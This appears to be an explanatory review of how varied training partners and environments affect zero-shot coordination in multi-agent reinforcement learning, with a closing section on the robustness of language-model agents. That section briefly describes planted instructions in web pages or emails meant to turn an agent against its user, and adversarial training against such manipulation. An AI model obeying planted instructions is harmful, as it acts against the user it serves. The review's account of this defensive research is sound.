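A team's score may not show whether the agent or its human partner did the adapting. In Strouse and colleagues' study, people delivered similar numbers of soups with either of two weaker agents, but significantly preferred the one trained with a model cloned from human play. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also counts collisions per delivery, which can show when a partner keeps getting in the way.

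An agent trained with varied partners may still not work out whom it is playing with. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes an "adaptivity gap" in agents trained as one response to a whole population. To address it, the paper groups similar partners and selects a strategy that suits the new partner's behavior. Working out whom the agent is playing with is harder when the partner is out of sight. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports that few methods explicitly estimate where an unseen partner is and what they are doing.

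The human studies of Fictitious Co-Play, MEP, HSP, CoMeDi and GOAT all used Overcooked, often in rounds of about a minute. They provide good evidence that training with varied partners helps an agent work with a stranger in a small kitchen, but they don't test long working relationships or jobs with hundreds of possible roles. Most of these agents also trained for the same kitchen they later worked in, although *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied kitchens.

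## Which helps more with new partners, varied partners or varied environments?

Varying the environment can prepare an agent for new partners better than varying its training partners does, even if the agent trains only with copies of itself. But the benefit depends on how the environments vary, and the agent still keeps some of the conventions it forms with its copies. The best results so far come from varying both, although the leading method also used much more training.

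A clean experiment would give two agents the same amount of training, one in a single environment with many partners and the other in many environments with a single partner. It would then test both with new partners, first in a familiar environment and then in a new one.

*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2021) tested each kind of variety separately in four games. Raising the number of training levels from 1 to 10,000 improved scores on new levels in all four. Raising the number of agents in the population helped in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, mostly when it went from one to two, but made no difference in a harvesting game or a traffic game. The population experiments used a single level, so they don't show which kind of variety better prepares an agent for a new partner on a new level.

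### The Dual Destination game

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) compared varied partners and varied environments directly in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, beginning with a small game called Dual Destination. Two agents start on opposite sides of a five-by-five grid with two green squares. The agents lose 1 point each step and earn 3 points for every step they spend on different green squares. One agent can go up and the other down, or the reverse, and both ways are equally good.

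Each self-play run settles on one of these conventions, so agents from different runs may head for the same square. Fictitious Co-Play exposes an agent to both, so the agent can learn to go up if its partner goes down and down if its partner goes up. This works on the training map, but the green squares never move during training, so the agent doesn't need to learn to look for them. When Jha and colleagues moved the squares and the starting positions, the Fictitious Co-Play agents failed.

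Their own method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), is ordinary self-play with the squares and starting positions in new places each episode. They kept the original map out of training, then used it to test pairs of CEC agents from different runs. The pairs scored 0.931. Perfect players would score 0.955, because they spend three steps walking and then gain 2 points on each of the remaining 97 steps:

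(97 × 2 − 3) / 200 = 0.955.

CEC probably succeeds because many conventions become inefficient when the map changes. "Red takes the upper square" works well on the original map, but on a random map it often makes both agents take a longer route. Going to whichever square is quicker to reach earns more reward, and independent training runs can all discover that rule.

Results from a harder version of the game support this explanation. Jha and colleagues added two pink squares. The agents could score on either colour, but both had to choose the same one. The table shows scores with new partners.

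| Training method | Original map | New maps |
|---|---|---|
| CEC | 0.404 | 0.446 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.251 | 0.005 |
| Self-play | 0.083 | 0.004 |

CEC still did best, but its score on the original map fell by more than half. On most maps, preferring green works about as well as preferring pink, so moving the squares does little to discourage either preference. The game is also harder to learn, so conventions may not explain the whole drop.

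### New arrangements in familiar kitchens

Jha and colleagues then repeated the comparison in Overcooked. Their generator starts with the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and places the pots, onions, plates and serving points at random, so that the cooks can still make soup. It also rotates some kitchens by 90 degrees. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 kitchens, and the researchers excluded the five standard arrangements from training.

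Each method trained agents for 3 billion steps. The methods compared with CEC trained them in one kitchen at a time, using self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T. In E3T, an agent trains with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, and also learns to predict its partner's actions.

CEC had the highest average score with new partners in the five standard kitchens, even though, unlike the other methods, it hadn't trained in them. In 100 new kitchens from the generator, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero. Training a CEC agent for another 100 million steps in one standard kitchen made it better there but worse in new kitchens.

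In a study with 80 human participants, CEC scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T. Participants still rated CEC as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and they bumped into it less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC gives way to people, which can lower the score when the person plays badly. E3T had an advantage because it had trained in the test kitchens. But a developer who knows in advance where a system will work can train it there too, and in that case training with varied partners gave the higher score.

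Varying the environment, such as by moving a pot in an Overcooked kitchen, can help an agent work with new partners because it gives the agent practice in more situations. According to *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), most failures between unfamiliar partners happen because an agent ends up in a situation it has never practised, not because two conventions clash. For example, a stranger might leave plates on several counters, and the agent might then stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

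One experiment collected situations from games between ten independently trained agents. Each agent then trained only with copies of itself, starting every episode from one of these situations. The average score with the other agents rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit and from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination. In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents already worked about as well with one another as with copies of themselves, so there was almost nothing to fix.

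Varying the kitchen layout probably helps in the same way, by making the agent practise in many situations. If so, Overcooked is a favorable test for varied environments. But practising in more situations was not enough in kitchens Gessler and colleagues built, where each cook lacks some information and has to interpret what the other is doing.

### Kitchens with new walls

Every kitchen in Jha and colleagues' experiment had walls from one of the five standard kitchens. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) removed that advantage in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* by generating the walls too, then tested agents in the standard kitchens. Agents trained directly in those kitchens averaged 217 points. The table shows how the best type of network did when trained in generated kitchens instead.

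| How the training kitchens were chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| PAIRED (a learned designer) | 13.1 |
| At random | 4.2 |
| PLR (replaying useful kitchens) | 0.7 |
| ACCEL (editing useful kitchens) | 0.6 |

About a quarter of the random kitchens were impossible, and many others required long, inefficient routes. These agents also trained for only about 400 million steps, so more training might have improved them.

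But making every kitchen solvable isn't enough either. Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them in 32 kitchens with different shapes, where they averaged 0.46 points, compared with 19.9 for PAIRED agents. So a generator can have 10^17 possible kitchens and still leave out most of the differences that matter.

The best way to choose among solvable kitchens may also differ from the best way to choose mazes. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) used 6,000 kitchens checked for solvability, and choosing them by the agents' score worked better than choosing them by regret.

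### Varying both

Jha and colleagues also varied the partners and the kitchens together by training E3T across their generated kitchens, with a partner that acted at random half the time. This method scored an average of 28.2 in the standard kitchens, compared with 130.5 for plain CEC. They suspect that noisy partners and changing kitchens together made learning too difficult for the size of the network and the length of training.

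Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, got much better results with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). It has two stages:

1. Train several agents separately by CEC, and save copies from early, middle and late in training.
2. Freeze these copies and train a new agent to work with them across many environments.

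CEC agents from different runs still behave differently, which is necessary for the method to gain from this population. In one situation in Counter Circuit, where an agent holding an onion stands just below a pot, some of the trained agents tend to move left, while others tend to move up or use the pot. In Coordination Ring, some prefer to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

Zhang and colleagues also used a game called Cooperative Foraging, in which two agents earn a reward only if both reach the same one of two goals and stay there. CEC agents did well with new goal locations but worse with new partners. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, CEC scored about half as high as CECP. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed whenever the goals moved.

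The two games reward different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Dual Destination one. Agents have to split up in Dual Destination, and their distances from the squares often settle who should go where, whereas in Cooperative Foraging they have to agree on a meeting place. One training run might learn to favor the goal nearer the first player, and another the goal nearer the second. Either rule would work wherever the goals are, so varying their locations wouldn't eliminate it. The same reasoning would explain why CEC struggled when agents had to agree on green or pink.

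In Overcooked, CECP beat CEC and five methods that trained in one kitchen at a time, both in the standard kitchens and in 100 new ones. It also had the highest average score in a study of 73 people, who rated it the most adaptive of the six agents they played with. Those agents didn't include E3T, which outscored CEC with people in the earlier study, so it's unclear whether CECP would beat E3T.

The comparison also didn't hold compute fixed. Training a CECP agent and its six partners takes 21 billion steps, 3 billion for each, which is seven times as many as training one CEC agent. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, CEC was still improving when its training ended, so some of CECP's lead might come from the extra training.

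### Learning to predict what happens next

CECP agents have an additional task during training, which is to predict the next state of the game. The network summarises everything it has seen so far in a list of numbers, *h*. From *h* and its own next action, it must predict the state that follows. Training maximises

score − *λ* × prediction loss,

where the prediction loss is −log P(next state | *h*, own action) and *λ* sets how much prediction counts. If the partner is about to put an onion in a pot, an accurate prediction has to include that onion. The agent therefore has to learn something about its partner as well as about the kitchen.

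Removing the prediction task clearly lowered scores with new partners throughout training. Zhang and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could use *h* to tell whether a partner came from early, middle or late in training, and that it became more accurate as the episode went on. The same kind of classifier could not do this using a CEC agent's network.

CECP agents also act differently with weaker partners. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot needs one more onion and the closer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to drop its onion in the closer pot, apparently because the partner is likely to bring the other one. With a weak partner, it tends to go to the upper pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking. This is good evidence that the agent adapts within an episode, at least to differences in skill.

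The choice of partners may matter more than prediction in making the combination work. E3T also learns to predict its partner's actions, but combining it with varied kitchens failed. Its partner acts at random half the time and so offers few consistent habits to learn, whereas CECP's partners include skilled agents with their own habits.

Varying both partners and environments had also worked before CECP. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2025) creates training partners by mixing the agent's own policy with random actions, sometimes biased toward particular actions. The joint version tries many pairs of partner and kitchen, then trains on those where the agent's results vary most relative to their average. All the methods in the table trained for 1 billion steps and were then tested with unfamiliar partners.

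| Training kitchens and partners | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random kitchens, self-play (CEC) | 41.4 | 20.3 | 12.7 |
| Random kitchens, random partners | 86.4 | 53.6 | 9.7 |
| Kitchens chosen for learnability, E3T partners | 81.7 | 41.1 | 7.4 |
| Kitchens and partners chosen together | 97.0 | 60.0 | 17.1 |

The clearest comparison is between the first two rows, which show that adding varied partners to random kitchens more than doubled the score in two layouts. Adding them slightly lowered the score in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a soup alone, so an erratic partner can hold up all the work. Choosing the partner and kitchen together gave the best result in all three layouts.

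Even training with E3T's noisy partners worked better than self-play in two of these kitchens, in contrast to Jha and colleagues' result. The test partners may explain the difference. Jha and colleagues paired agents trained by the same method, while this test included partners that moved at random, stood still or did only part of the job. Training with an erratic partner helps an agent work with other erratic partners, but it may be poor preparation for a competent partner the agent has never met.

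Changes to the environment can also produce varied partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* uses a game in which four agents must each reach a different destination, so there are 24 ways to assign the destinations. Agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play averaged 987 with copies of themselves but only 236 with agents from other runs. The paper's method penalises training partners for entering certain states, as if parts of the map were closed to them, which pushes them toward other assignments. The main agent, which trains with these partners on the normal map, averaged 957 with agents from other runs.

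## Can diversity be measured in a way that predicts robustness?

No diversity metric has yet reliably predicted how well an agent performs with new partners or opponents. If all the training partners behave alike, the agent usually does badly with unfamiliar ones. But once a population has some variety, a higher diversity score doesn't consistently mean a more robust agent. In one comparison in Overcooked, the population with the most varied behavior produced the agent that performed worst with unfamiliar partners.

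One problem is that researchers don't agree on what diversity is. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that algorithms for finding diverse strategies have no consistent definition of it. The metrics differ mainly in whether they compare actions, events, descriptions, payoffs or best responses.

### Five ways to compare the same partners

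Suppose three cooks work in a kitchen with a counter in the middle. Two only load onions into the pot, and the third only serves soup.

| Partner | Direction around the counter | Soups with an agent that serves | Soups with an agent that loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| First loader | Clockwise | 3 | 0 |
| Second loader | Anticlockwise | 3 | 0 |
| Server | Clockwise | 0 | 3 |

The two loaders move differently, but the best response to either is to serve. The server walks the same way as the first loader, but the best response to it is to load. An agent that trains with both loaders therefore learns only to serve, while one that trains with a loader and the server can learn both jobs.

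Some metrics compare actions. A simple one is the chance that two partners do the same thing in the same situation *s*:

agreement = Σ π₁(*a* | *s*) · π₂(*a* | *s*), averaged over situations,

where π₁(*a* | *s*) is the first partner's probability of taking action *a*, and the sum runs over all actions. While the cooks are just walking, the two loaders have an agreement of 0, and the first loader and the server have an agreement of 1. A developer who wanted low agreement would pick the two loaders, which is the wrong pair. Low agreement, like a high MEP bonus, can also come from random behavior.

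*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) tracked this kind of agreement in Hanabi. Without a reward for diversity, agreement rose to 1, and the main agent did well in training but poorly with new partners. A very large reward for diversity made the partners worse at the game without making them more varied.

Counting events avoids the problem of routes. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, count how often each team completes various sub-tasks, such as picking up an onion. They scale the counts to run from 0 to 10 and calculate

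event dispersion = Σ log(λᵢ + 0.000001),

where λ₁ to λ₅ are the five largest eigenvalues of the counts' covariance matrix. These are the variances along the five directions in which the teams differ most, so the sum approximates the logarithm of the volume that the teams fill. Suppose there are only two events, and each count has a variance of 4. If the counts are unrelated, both eigenvalues are 4 and the dispersion is 2.8. If the counts always rise and fall together, the eigenvalues are 8 and 0, and the dispersion is −11.7.

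The two loaders have the same event counts, so this metric correctly groups them together. But a cook who repeatedly picks up onions and leaves them on the floor would also have unusual counts, and would raise the dispersion despite being of little use as a training partner.

PopGen, the method in which a language model writes the partners, compares descriptions. Teiletche and colleagues convert each partner's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and take the average distance between all pairs:

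*D* = 2/(*K*(*K* − 1)) · Σ √(2(1 − *e*ₖ · *e*ₗ)),

where *K* is the number of partners and each embedding *e* has length 1. Two identical descriptions have a distance of 0, and two embeddings at right angles have a distance of 1.41. "Only loads onions" describes both loaders, so their distance is 0 as long as nobody mentions the route. However, the metric measures what the partners were meant to do, which their play didn't always match.

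Payoff metrics compare results, mostly in competitive games. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, wanted a measure that ignores differences with no effect on who wins, and also ignores "agents that lose in new and surprising ways". Their measure is

effective diversity = Σ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ · max(*A*ᵢⱼ, 0),

where *A*ᵢⱼ is agent *i*'s average result against agent *j*, and *p*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the population's equilibrium mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, each share is 1/3 and there are three winning pairings, so effective diversity is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. If one agent beats all the others, it takes the whole mixture and effective diversity is zero.

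Another payoff metric, from *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021), uses determinants. Let *M* be the payoff matrix and let *L* = *MM*ᵀ, which compares every pair of rows. The measure is

expected cardinality = Tr(*I* − (*L* + *I*)⁻¹) = Σ λᵢ/(1 + λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *L*. It equals the expected size of a random set of policies, drawn with a probability proportional to the determinant of that set's part of *L*. The determinant is zero if two policies in the set have identical payoffs, so such sets never come up. For rock-paper-scissors the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0, and the measure is 3/4 + 3/4 + 0 = 1.5.

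Best-response metrics compare what each partner requires of the agent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, train a best response to each partner, record its event counts as a list θ, and calculate

best-response diversity = det(*K*), where *K*ᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ.

In the kitchen example, "serve" is represented as (1, 0) and "load" as (0, 1). For the two loaders, every entry of *K* is 1, so the determinant is 0. For a loader and the server, *K* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the determinant is 1. Of the metrics, only the determinant is designed to capture how many different jobs the agent has to learn.

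### Using best responses to choose a test

ZSC-Eval uses best-response diversity to choose test partners. It works in four steps:

1. Draw many rewards at random, each adding bonuses or penalties for certain events to the normal game score.
2. For each reward, train a partner that pursues it and an agent that learns the best response.
3. Choose the group of partners whose best responses have the largest determinant.
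4. Add less skilled copies of those partners, saved earlier in training.

An agent's result with each partner is its score divided by the best response's score with the same partner. An agent gets 0.75 for earning 15 of a possible 20 points with a weak partner, or 60 of a possible 80 with a strong one. Without this adjustment, the partners with the highest scores would dominate the average.

Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods this way and compared the ranking with results from human players. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

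| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Cloned humans | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The table is encouraging but weak evidence, because with only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The method also depends on someone listing the right events in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a complete list is hard to make.

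In the tests, agents fell further short of the best response with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones, and larger training populations helped less with the experts. Wang and colleagues suspect that enlarging existing populations doesn't add enough different kinds of expert. In most kitchens, larger populations made little visible difference until the game offered several recipes, which gave the cooks more ways to cooperate.

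This supports using best responses to choose test partners. It doesn't show that a training population with higher best-response diversity produces a better agent, because only the test partners were chosen this way.

### The most varied population did worst

Hedayatian and colleagues expected more varied partners to help, and built a population to cover as many behaviors as possible. They used quality-diversity search, which looks for many good solutions that differ in chosen ways instead of one best solution.

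Their search described each team by three counts: onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put in the pot. Dividing each count into ten intervals gave a grid of 1,000 cells. The search created teams, ran each one, and placed it in the cell that matched its counts. If the cell already held a team, the search kept the one with the higher score. The QD-score is the total score of all the teams in the grid, so the search could raise it by filling an empty cell or by replacing a team with a better one.

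The researchers ran 25,000 candidate teams, then trained an agent with the resulting population. They compared this agent with agents trained on four existing kinds of population, using six kitchens and three random seeds. The test partners came from ZSC-Eval.

| Population | Performance with strangers | Partner-modelling score | Event dispersion | Skill variance | Events and score combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
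| HSP | 0.51 | 32.81 | 8.61 | 14.32 | 9.22 |
| MEP | 0.47 | 9.82 | 6.65 | 16.97 | 7.50 |
| TrajeDi | 0.46 | 6.59 | 7.24 | 16.24 | 7.99 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.38 | 11.84 | 7.46 | 16.36 | 8.20 |
| Quality-diversity search | 0.24 | −8.55 | 10.34 | 4.77 | 10.72 |

The search produced the most varied of the five populations, as measured by event dispersion, but its agent did worst with strangers. The rank correlation between event dispersion and performance was −0.4, whether or not the dispersion included the teams' scores. Skill variance, which measures how much the teams' scores differ, had a correlation of 0.3 with performance.

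The partner-modelling score had a correlation of 0.7. To measure it, Hedayatian and colleagues paired each agent with one training partner for the first half of an episode, then either kept that partner or swapped in another. The score is the average loss from swapping:

loss = score with the same partner throughout − score with a swap halfway.

If an agent has worked out its partner's habits, suddenly swapping the partner should leave it with the wrong expectations and lower its score. The agent trained on the quality-diversity population scored slightly higher with a swap than without one, which suggests that it had learned to act the same way with everyone.

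These correlations are weak evidence because they come from only five populations in one game. If performance were unrelated to the partner-modelling score, a correlation of 0.7 or more would still occur in 14 of the 120 possible orderings, or about 12% of the time. Both correlations also depend heavily on the quality-diversity population. Without it, they would be 0.2 for event dispersion and 0.4 for partner modelling.

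It is also unclear why that population did badly. It had the widest spread of events but by far the lowest skill variance, so its agent may have failed because it hadn't practiced with weaker or stronger partners. Strouse and colleagues had found that adding partners from different stages of training helped a lot in the same game. The search may also have kept some useless partners, since a team that puts nothing in the pot, and so can't make soup, can still earn a place in the grid.

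The test favored HSP because ZSC-Eval's test partners are trained in much the same way as HSP's training partners. HSP had both the highest partner-modelling score and the best performance, so this advantage could have strengthened the correlation between the two measures.

Even if partner modelling predicts performance, a developer can't use this score to choose a population in advance, because measuring it requires a trained agent. The score is also in game points, so an agent that earns more can lose more points from a swap. The experiment is still a good counterexample to the idea that covering more behaviors is enough, but it doesn't show that variety itself does harm.

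### Why did PopGen find that diversity helps?

Teiletche and colleagues found the opposite relation in the same game. They trained agents with PopGen populations of eight partners that had between one and eight distinct behaviors. A population with one behavior was eight copies of the same partner. Average embedding distance rose from 0 with one behavior to 0.51 with four, then levelled off, and average reward followed much the same pattern.

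One difference between the studies is the starting point. Going from eight identical partners to four kinds is a large change in a kitchen with only a few jobs, whereas none of Hedayatian and colleagues' populations consisted of copies of one partner. The PopGen and Hanabi results are both consistent with variety helping a lot at first and much less later.

Another difference is that the PopGen populations all came from the same generator, while the five populations in the other study came from different methods and differed in skill as well as behavior. PopGen also filters its descriptions for quality. Without that step, a language model could get a high embedding distance by describing nonsense.

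Even with the filter, PopGen's descriptions were more varied but lower in quality than descriptions each generated separately. In sets of 30, PopGen's descriptions had an average distance of 0.73 and a quality rating of 12.7 out of 15, compared with 0.45 and 14.5 for those generated separately.

The test partners differed too. PopGen's test partners were scripts for particular kitchen jobs, and its training descriptions also divided behavior into recognisable jobs. A population that covered more kinds of job was therefore likely to include a member similar to each test partner.

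PopGen's experiment also doesn't separate embedding distance from the number of behaviors. Eight copies of one behavior have an average distance of zero, which suggests that the average includes pairs of identical partners. Of the 28 possible pairs, 16 differ when there are two behaviors with four copies each, and 24 differ when there are four behaviors with two copies each. The average distance therefore rises even if the new behaviors are no more different from one another than the old ones. A better test would keep the number of behaviors fixed and vary only how different they are.

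### A more diverse league can be just as exploitable

In competitive games, a developer can compare diversity with a precise measure of robustness. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu et al., 2023) defines population exploitability as the exploitability of the safest mixture of strategies a population can form. For example, a population with only rock and paper is safest if it plays rock a third of the time and paper the rest, which limits the best opponent to an average gain of 1/3 per game.

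| Population | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock, paper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Rock, paper, two copies of scissors | 1/3 | 1.67 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, adding paper to a population that only plays rock makes it much safer, but its effective diversity stays at zero because paper beats rock. Expected cardinality rises when a population gains a second copy of scissors, even though the copy adds no new way to play.

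Yao and colleagues prove that a more serious mismatch is possible. Many diversity methods try to enlarge the "gamescape", the set of all payoffs that mixtures of the population can achieve against the current opponents. In their counterexample, one player can also play improved versions of rock, paper and scissors, each of which beats its ordinary version. That player's population already contains the first three policies in the table below and can add one of the last two. The current opponents play only rock, paper or an even mixture of the two.

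| Policy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Improved rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Improved paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: improved scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half rock, half improved rock | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Improved scissors has exactly the same payoffs as scissors against the current opponents, so it adds nothing to the gamescape. The other candidate enlarges the gamescape because its payoffs against rock and paper total −0.5, and no mixture of the existing policies totals less than zero. A method that rewards a larger gamescape would therefore choose the other candidate.

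That is the wrong choice. The original three policies can guarantee an average payoff of 0.2 against any opponent. Adding improved scissors raises this to 0.33, while adding the second candidate leaves it at 0.2 because improved rock always does at least as well as that candidate. The gamescape doesn't reflect the value of improved scissors because no current opponent plays scissors. It can also reward an agent for losing on purpose, since an unusual loss counts as a new payoff.

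Yao and colleagues propose rewarding each new policy for being different from every mixture the population can already form:

score against the opponents' mixture + λ · distance to the nearest existing mixture,

where λ sets how much the distance counts. The distance compares action probabilities, and adding a policy outside the existing mixtures can never raise population exploitability. In the bidding game Goofspiel, their method won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO.

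Comparing actions is useful in a league, though it was misleading in the kitchen, because the final mixture can give a useless policy no weight. The policy then does no harm beyond wasting the compute used to train it. In a cooperative population, a useless partner takes up episodes that the agent could have spent with a better one. The guarantee for leagues is only that a population doesn't become more exploitable when it gains a policy, so it can't be used to tell which of two unrelated populations is safer.

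Effective diversity has a mixed record as a training target. Balduzzi and colleagues found that a version of PSRO designed to increase it beat ordinary PSRO in two games about dividing limited resources. In Yao and colleagues' Goofspiel experiment, the same version won only 39% of games against ordinary PSRO.

### What a coverage metric needs to refer to

A coverage metric needs to take into account the partners or opponents the agent may meet after release. So does the coverage bound, which compares how common each variant is in deployment and in training. A metric calculated from the training population alone can show that the partners are all alike, but not that they differ in the ways that will matter in deployment.

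For cooperation, the metric should also refer to what those partners require of the agent. A developer could list the partners they expect, then check whether a best response to some training partner would also work with each one. For an expected partner *t*, this would be

coverage of *t* = max over training partners *s* of [R(BR(*s*), *t*) / R(BR(*t*), *t*)],

where BR(*s*) is the best response to *s*, and R is the score it earns with *t*. In the example kitchen, training with the two loaders gives a new loader a coverage of 1 and a server a coverage of 0. Replacing either loader with a server raises the second figure to 1, even if all the cooks walk the same way around the counter.

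This would still be only a partial check. High coverage would mean that training had rewarded the right response to each expected partner, but the agent might not learn to recognise when to use each one. The partner-swap test may therefore be useful alongside a coverage metric, though the evidence for it is weak so far.

A list of expected opponents is less useful in competition, because a rival can look for a strategy that isn't on it. The metric then has to account for the best opponent that anyone could train, which makes it a measure of exploitability. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly in large games, so the developer still has to freeze the agent and train new opponents against it.

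## Does variety in training make language-model agents more robust?

Varied training can make language-model agents more robust, but the benefit depends on what varies. Practice with misleading tool descriptions helps an agent cope with more of them, and training in many apps helps it use new apps. Training in a single environment often makes an agent worse in others. OpenAI has used a trained attacker to make its models much harder to manipulate, although some attacks still succeed.

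### How a language-model agent trains

A language-model agent reads a task and writes an action, such as a web search or a call to a software tool. The environment returns text, such as search results or an error message, and the agent writes its next action. At the end, a program checks the result. The reward is often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets

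advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions from attempts with a positive advantage. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the agent learns nothing from that task, so tasks that are far too easy or too hard are wasted, as with mazes.

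After release, an agent may encounter mistyped requests, tools that have unfamiliar names or stop responding, or a completely new kind of job. Someone may plant instructions in a web page or email to make the agent act against its user.

### Practice with faulty tools

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the robotics method of domain randomization to tool use. It starts with 199 short tasks in which an agent must call the right tool with the right inputs, then alters them in 22 ways, each based on a documented failure. The table shows how much accuracy typically fell across 21 models.

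| What changes | Example | Typical drop |
|---|---|---|
| The text the agent reads | Typos, or a reworded request | Under 5 points |
| The tools on offer | A second tool with the same name | 10–20 points |
| The information for choosing a tool | A misleading name or description | About 40 points |
| The result of a tool call | A timeout or garbled data | About 30 points |

Larger models were not reliably more robust. When tool calls failed, the 8-billion-parameter version of a model called LoopTool lost 30 points and the 32-billion version lost 40.

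Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a published recipe that uses 4,000 clean examples, but they replaced every example with an altered one, drawn evenly from the 16 alterations in the first three groups. They left out failed tool calls to test whether the training would generalize to them. The table gives accuracy in each condition, calculated from the drops they reported.

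| Test condition | Before training | Trained on clean examples | Trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks | 60.8% | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Altered text | 59.4% | 61.8% | 63.4% |
| Extra tools | 41.3% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Misleading information | 16.2% | 18.8% | 31.2% |
| Failed tool calls (not in training) | 37.1% | 32.3% | 41.2% |

The altered examples helped most with misleading information, which the agent had practised on. They also raised accuracy after failed tool calls by 9 points, mainly because the agent gave up less often. It didn't make a second call 240 times, down from 380.

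The model had scored 37.1% before any training, so about half of that 9-point gain only recovered what it had lost in clean training. The test also rewards persistence, because a correct second call always earns full credit. In real use, repeating a call won't help if the agent has the wrong password.

Another experiment measured how much of the gain comes from training on the same kind of problem as the test. Training with altered text and extra tools, but no misleading information, raised accuracy on problems with misleading information from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included all three raised it to 30.3%, so a little over a third of the gain came without direct practice.

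Training on altered examples did not measurably lower performance on clean tasks, though the margin of error was about 6.5 points, so the test could have missed a small drop. A version trained on half clean and half altered examples did about as well overall, so a developer may not need to give up clean examples. These results come from one small model on single-step tasks and may not carry over to agents that work for hours, which have more chances both to recover from errors and to compound them.

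### Training in one environment and working in another

An agent deployed in a new domain faces a different job, not just a familiar one made harder by faulty tools. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. The agent buys products in WebShop, does household chores in ALFWorld, carries out laboratory experiments in SciWorld, and solves puzzles in Sokoban by pushing a box to a target.

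The model could do almost nothing in SciWorld at first, so in one set of experiments the researchers had it imitate sample runs from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop before reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates from those experiments, with the score in the training environment in bold.

| Training environment | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld | Average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
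| None | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% | |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 6.7 points |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% | 4.7 points |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% | 3.7 points |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** | 2.2 points |

Training on any one environment raised the agent's score there and lowered its scores on the other three. Liu and colleagues found two properties of the training environment that predicted the size of the loss, which were how much text the agent has to read at each step and how many steps a task takes. SciWorld and Sokoban have both long descriptions and long tasks. ALFWorld's descriptions are about half as long, and WebShop's tasks are shorter. Realism did not predict transfer, since training on Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, lowered the other scores less than training on ALFWorld's realistic household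 chores.

ALFWorld also produced the largest gain in its own score, so agents may lose more elsewhere when they learn more. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained agents on Sokoban for twice as long, until the agents had gained about 68 points there. These agents still did better in other environments than agents trained on ALFWorld or WebShop. But with only four environments, it is easy to find two properties that fit the results, and the researchers call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

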